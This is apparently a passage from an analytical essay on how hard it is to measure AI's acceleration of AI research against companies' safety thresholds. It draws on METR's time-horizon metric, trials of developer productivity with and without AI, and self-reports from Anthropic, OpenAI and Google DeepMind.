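The post proposes that OpenAI should instead stop when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form

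chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours and b = 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the model itself may finish them in minutes.

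So the unit is an hour of skilled human work, and its size depends on the human's tools. If an AI assistant let people do every task in half the time, the model with a two-hour horizon would have a one-hour horizon, even though the model had not changed. If METR had timed people again each year with the latest assistants, and people had become 1.5 times as fast each year, a horizon that doubled annually would have appeared to grow by only a third each year. METR instead reuses the recorded times, so those for the original set of tasks reflect the tools of early 2025 at the latest. This makes it in effect a fixed standard, suitable for tracking a model's ability (A) over several years. It does not measure how far that model is ahead of, or behind, people who work with AI today.

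METR's time horizons also depend on whom it timed. For some tasks from its own codebase, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon of a few hours therefore measures how long tasks take skilled newcomers, whereas an AI's creators know their own systems very well. A task that takes a newcomer a day may take one of the AI's makers only an hour or two.

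METR cannot currently measure time horizons as long as the proposed two-month limit, which is more than 300 hours of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To enforce the limit, somebody would first have to build tasks about twenty times as long and pay people to do them.

### Trials with experienced developers

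A more direct way to measure how much AI adds is to have the same people work with and without it. METR did this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large open-source projects and had contributed to them for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Anthropic's models of the time.

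Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. This result is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed, because the interval is wide, the developers already knew the code very well, and the tools have since improved greatly. The gap between their estimates and the measured result is more lasting evidence, since a company that asks its staff how much faster they are than in 2024 relies on the same kind of judgement, over a much longer period.

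METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that it was changing the design. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now appeared to need 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the true effect was probably larger.

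Any threshold tied to a past year is hard to measure, because fewer and fewer people can show what research is like without AI. Even a perfect trial in 2026 would compare assisted developers with unassisted developers of 2026, who may be out of practice at working without AI. If a task took a developer ten hours in 2024, and now takes the same person twelve hours without AI and six with it, the trial would show that AI doubles their speed, but they are only about 1.7 times as fast as they were in 2024. The 2024 baseline can come only from records made that year, so companies that didn't time their researchers then can't measure it now.

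### The companies' own measurements

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies. Google DeepMind says it may use its own progress in accelerating research as evidence of whether it is near a threshold, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into such research than it does. This is sensible, but it leaves the judgement with the company whose work might have to stop. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and not specifying when or how outside experts would be involved.

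In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

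The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude had taken over 26% of what researchers used to do and did it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The actual effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if much of the work Claude leads would not otherwise have been done. Even an index of 100% would not mean that Claude had reached Bostrom's crossover, which also counts work done outside the company.

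Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This fits the calculation above, and on that finding its threshold for the pace of progress had not been met. But a company progressing at 1.8 times its baseline rate could report the same thing, and a further gain of 11% would take it to the threshold. A published estimate with its uncertainty would be more useful to outsiders than a statement that the figure is below two.

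In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

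"A few days" of a skilled researcher's time raises the same problem as METR's hours. The intern is more impressive if the researcher needs a few days even with last year's AI than if the researcher works as people did in 2024. The claim also doesn't translate into the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, which is about the effect on researchers compared with 2024. An intern that needs constant checking might add little to their output, while one that works unattended on many tasks at once might add more than a single mid-career engineer. To relate the claim to the threshold, OpenAI would have to publish how much more its researchers get done and which year it is comparing with.

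### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A speed-up since 2024, however large, doesn't show that each round of improvement is producing the next. Two companies could both reach 1.8 times their 2024 pace after two years, one by gaining 20% in the first year and 50% in the second, the other by gaining 50% and then 20%. Comparing each year with the one before, which was so misleading as a trigger for precautions, does show that the first company's gains are growing and the other's are shrinking.

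Even the first company's research might have sped up without any feedback from AI to AI research, if the company spent far more on computers in the second year. The feedback is strong enough to sustain itself only if the gains would continue with spending and staff held constant. In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's terms, r, the return on research effort, has to be above 1. With r at 0.5, a company could still reach two or five times its 2024 pace by adding computers and copies of its AI every year, but its progress would slow when the money for them ran out.

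Anthropic's threshold partly covers whether the acceleration would sustain itself, because it requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". OpenAI requires only that the fivefold pace be sustainable for several months. While the spending lasts, the absence of self-sustaining feedback is limited comfort to the people who have to respond, because five years' progress in one year is just as hard to supervise whether it comes from more computers or better algorithms. But the source of the acceleration affects what could slow it down. A limit on hardware would end an acceleration that depends on buying more of it, but if r is above 1, research could go on accelerating on the machines that companies already own.
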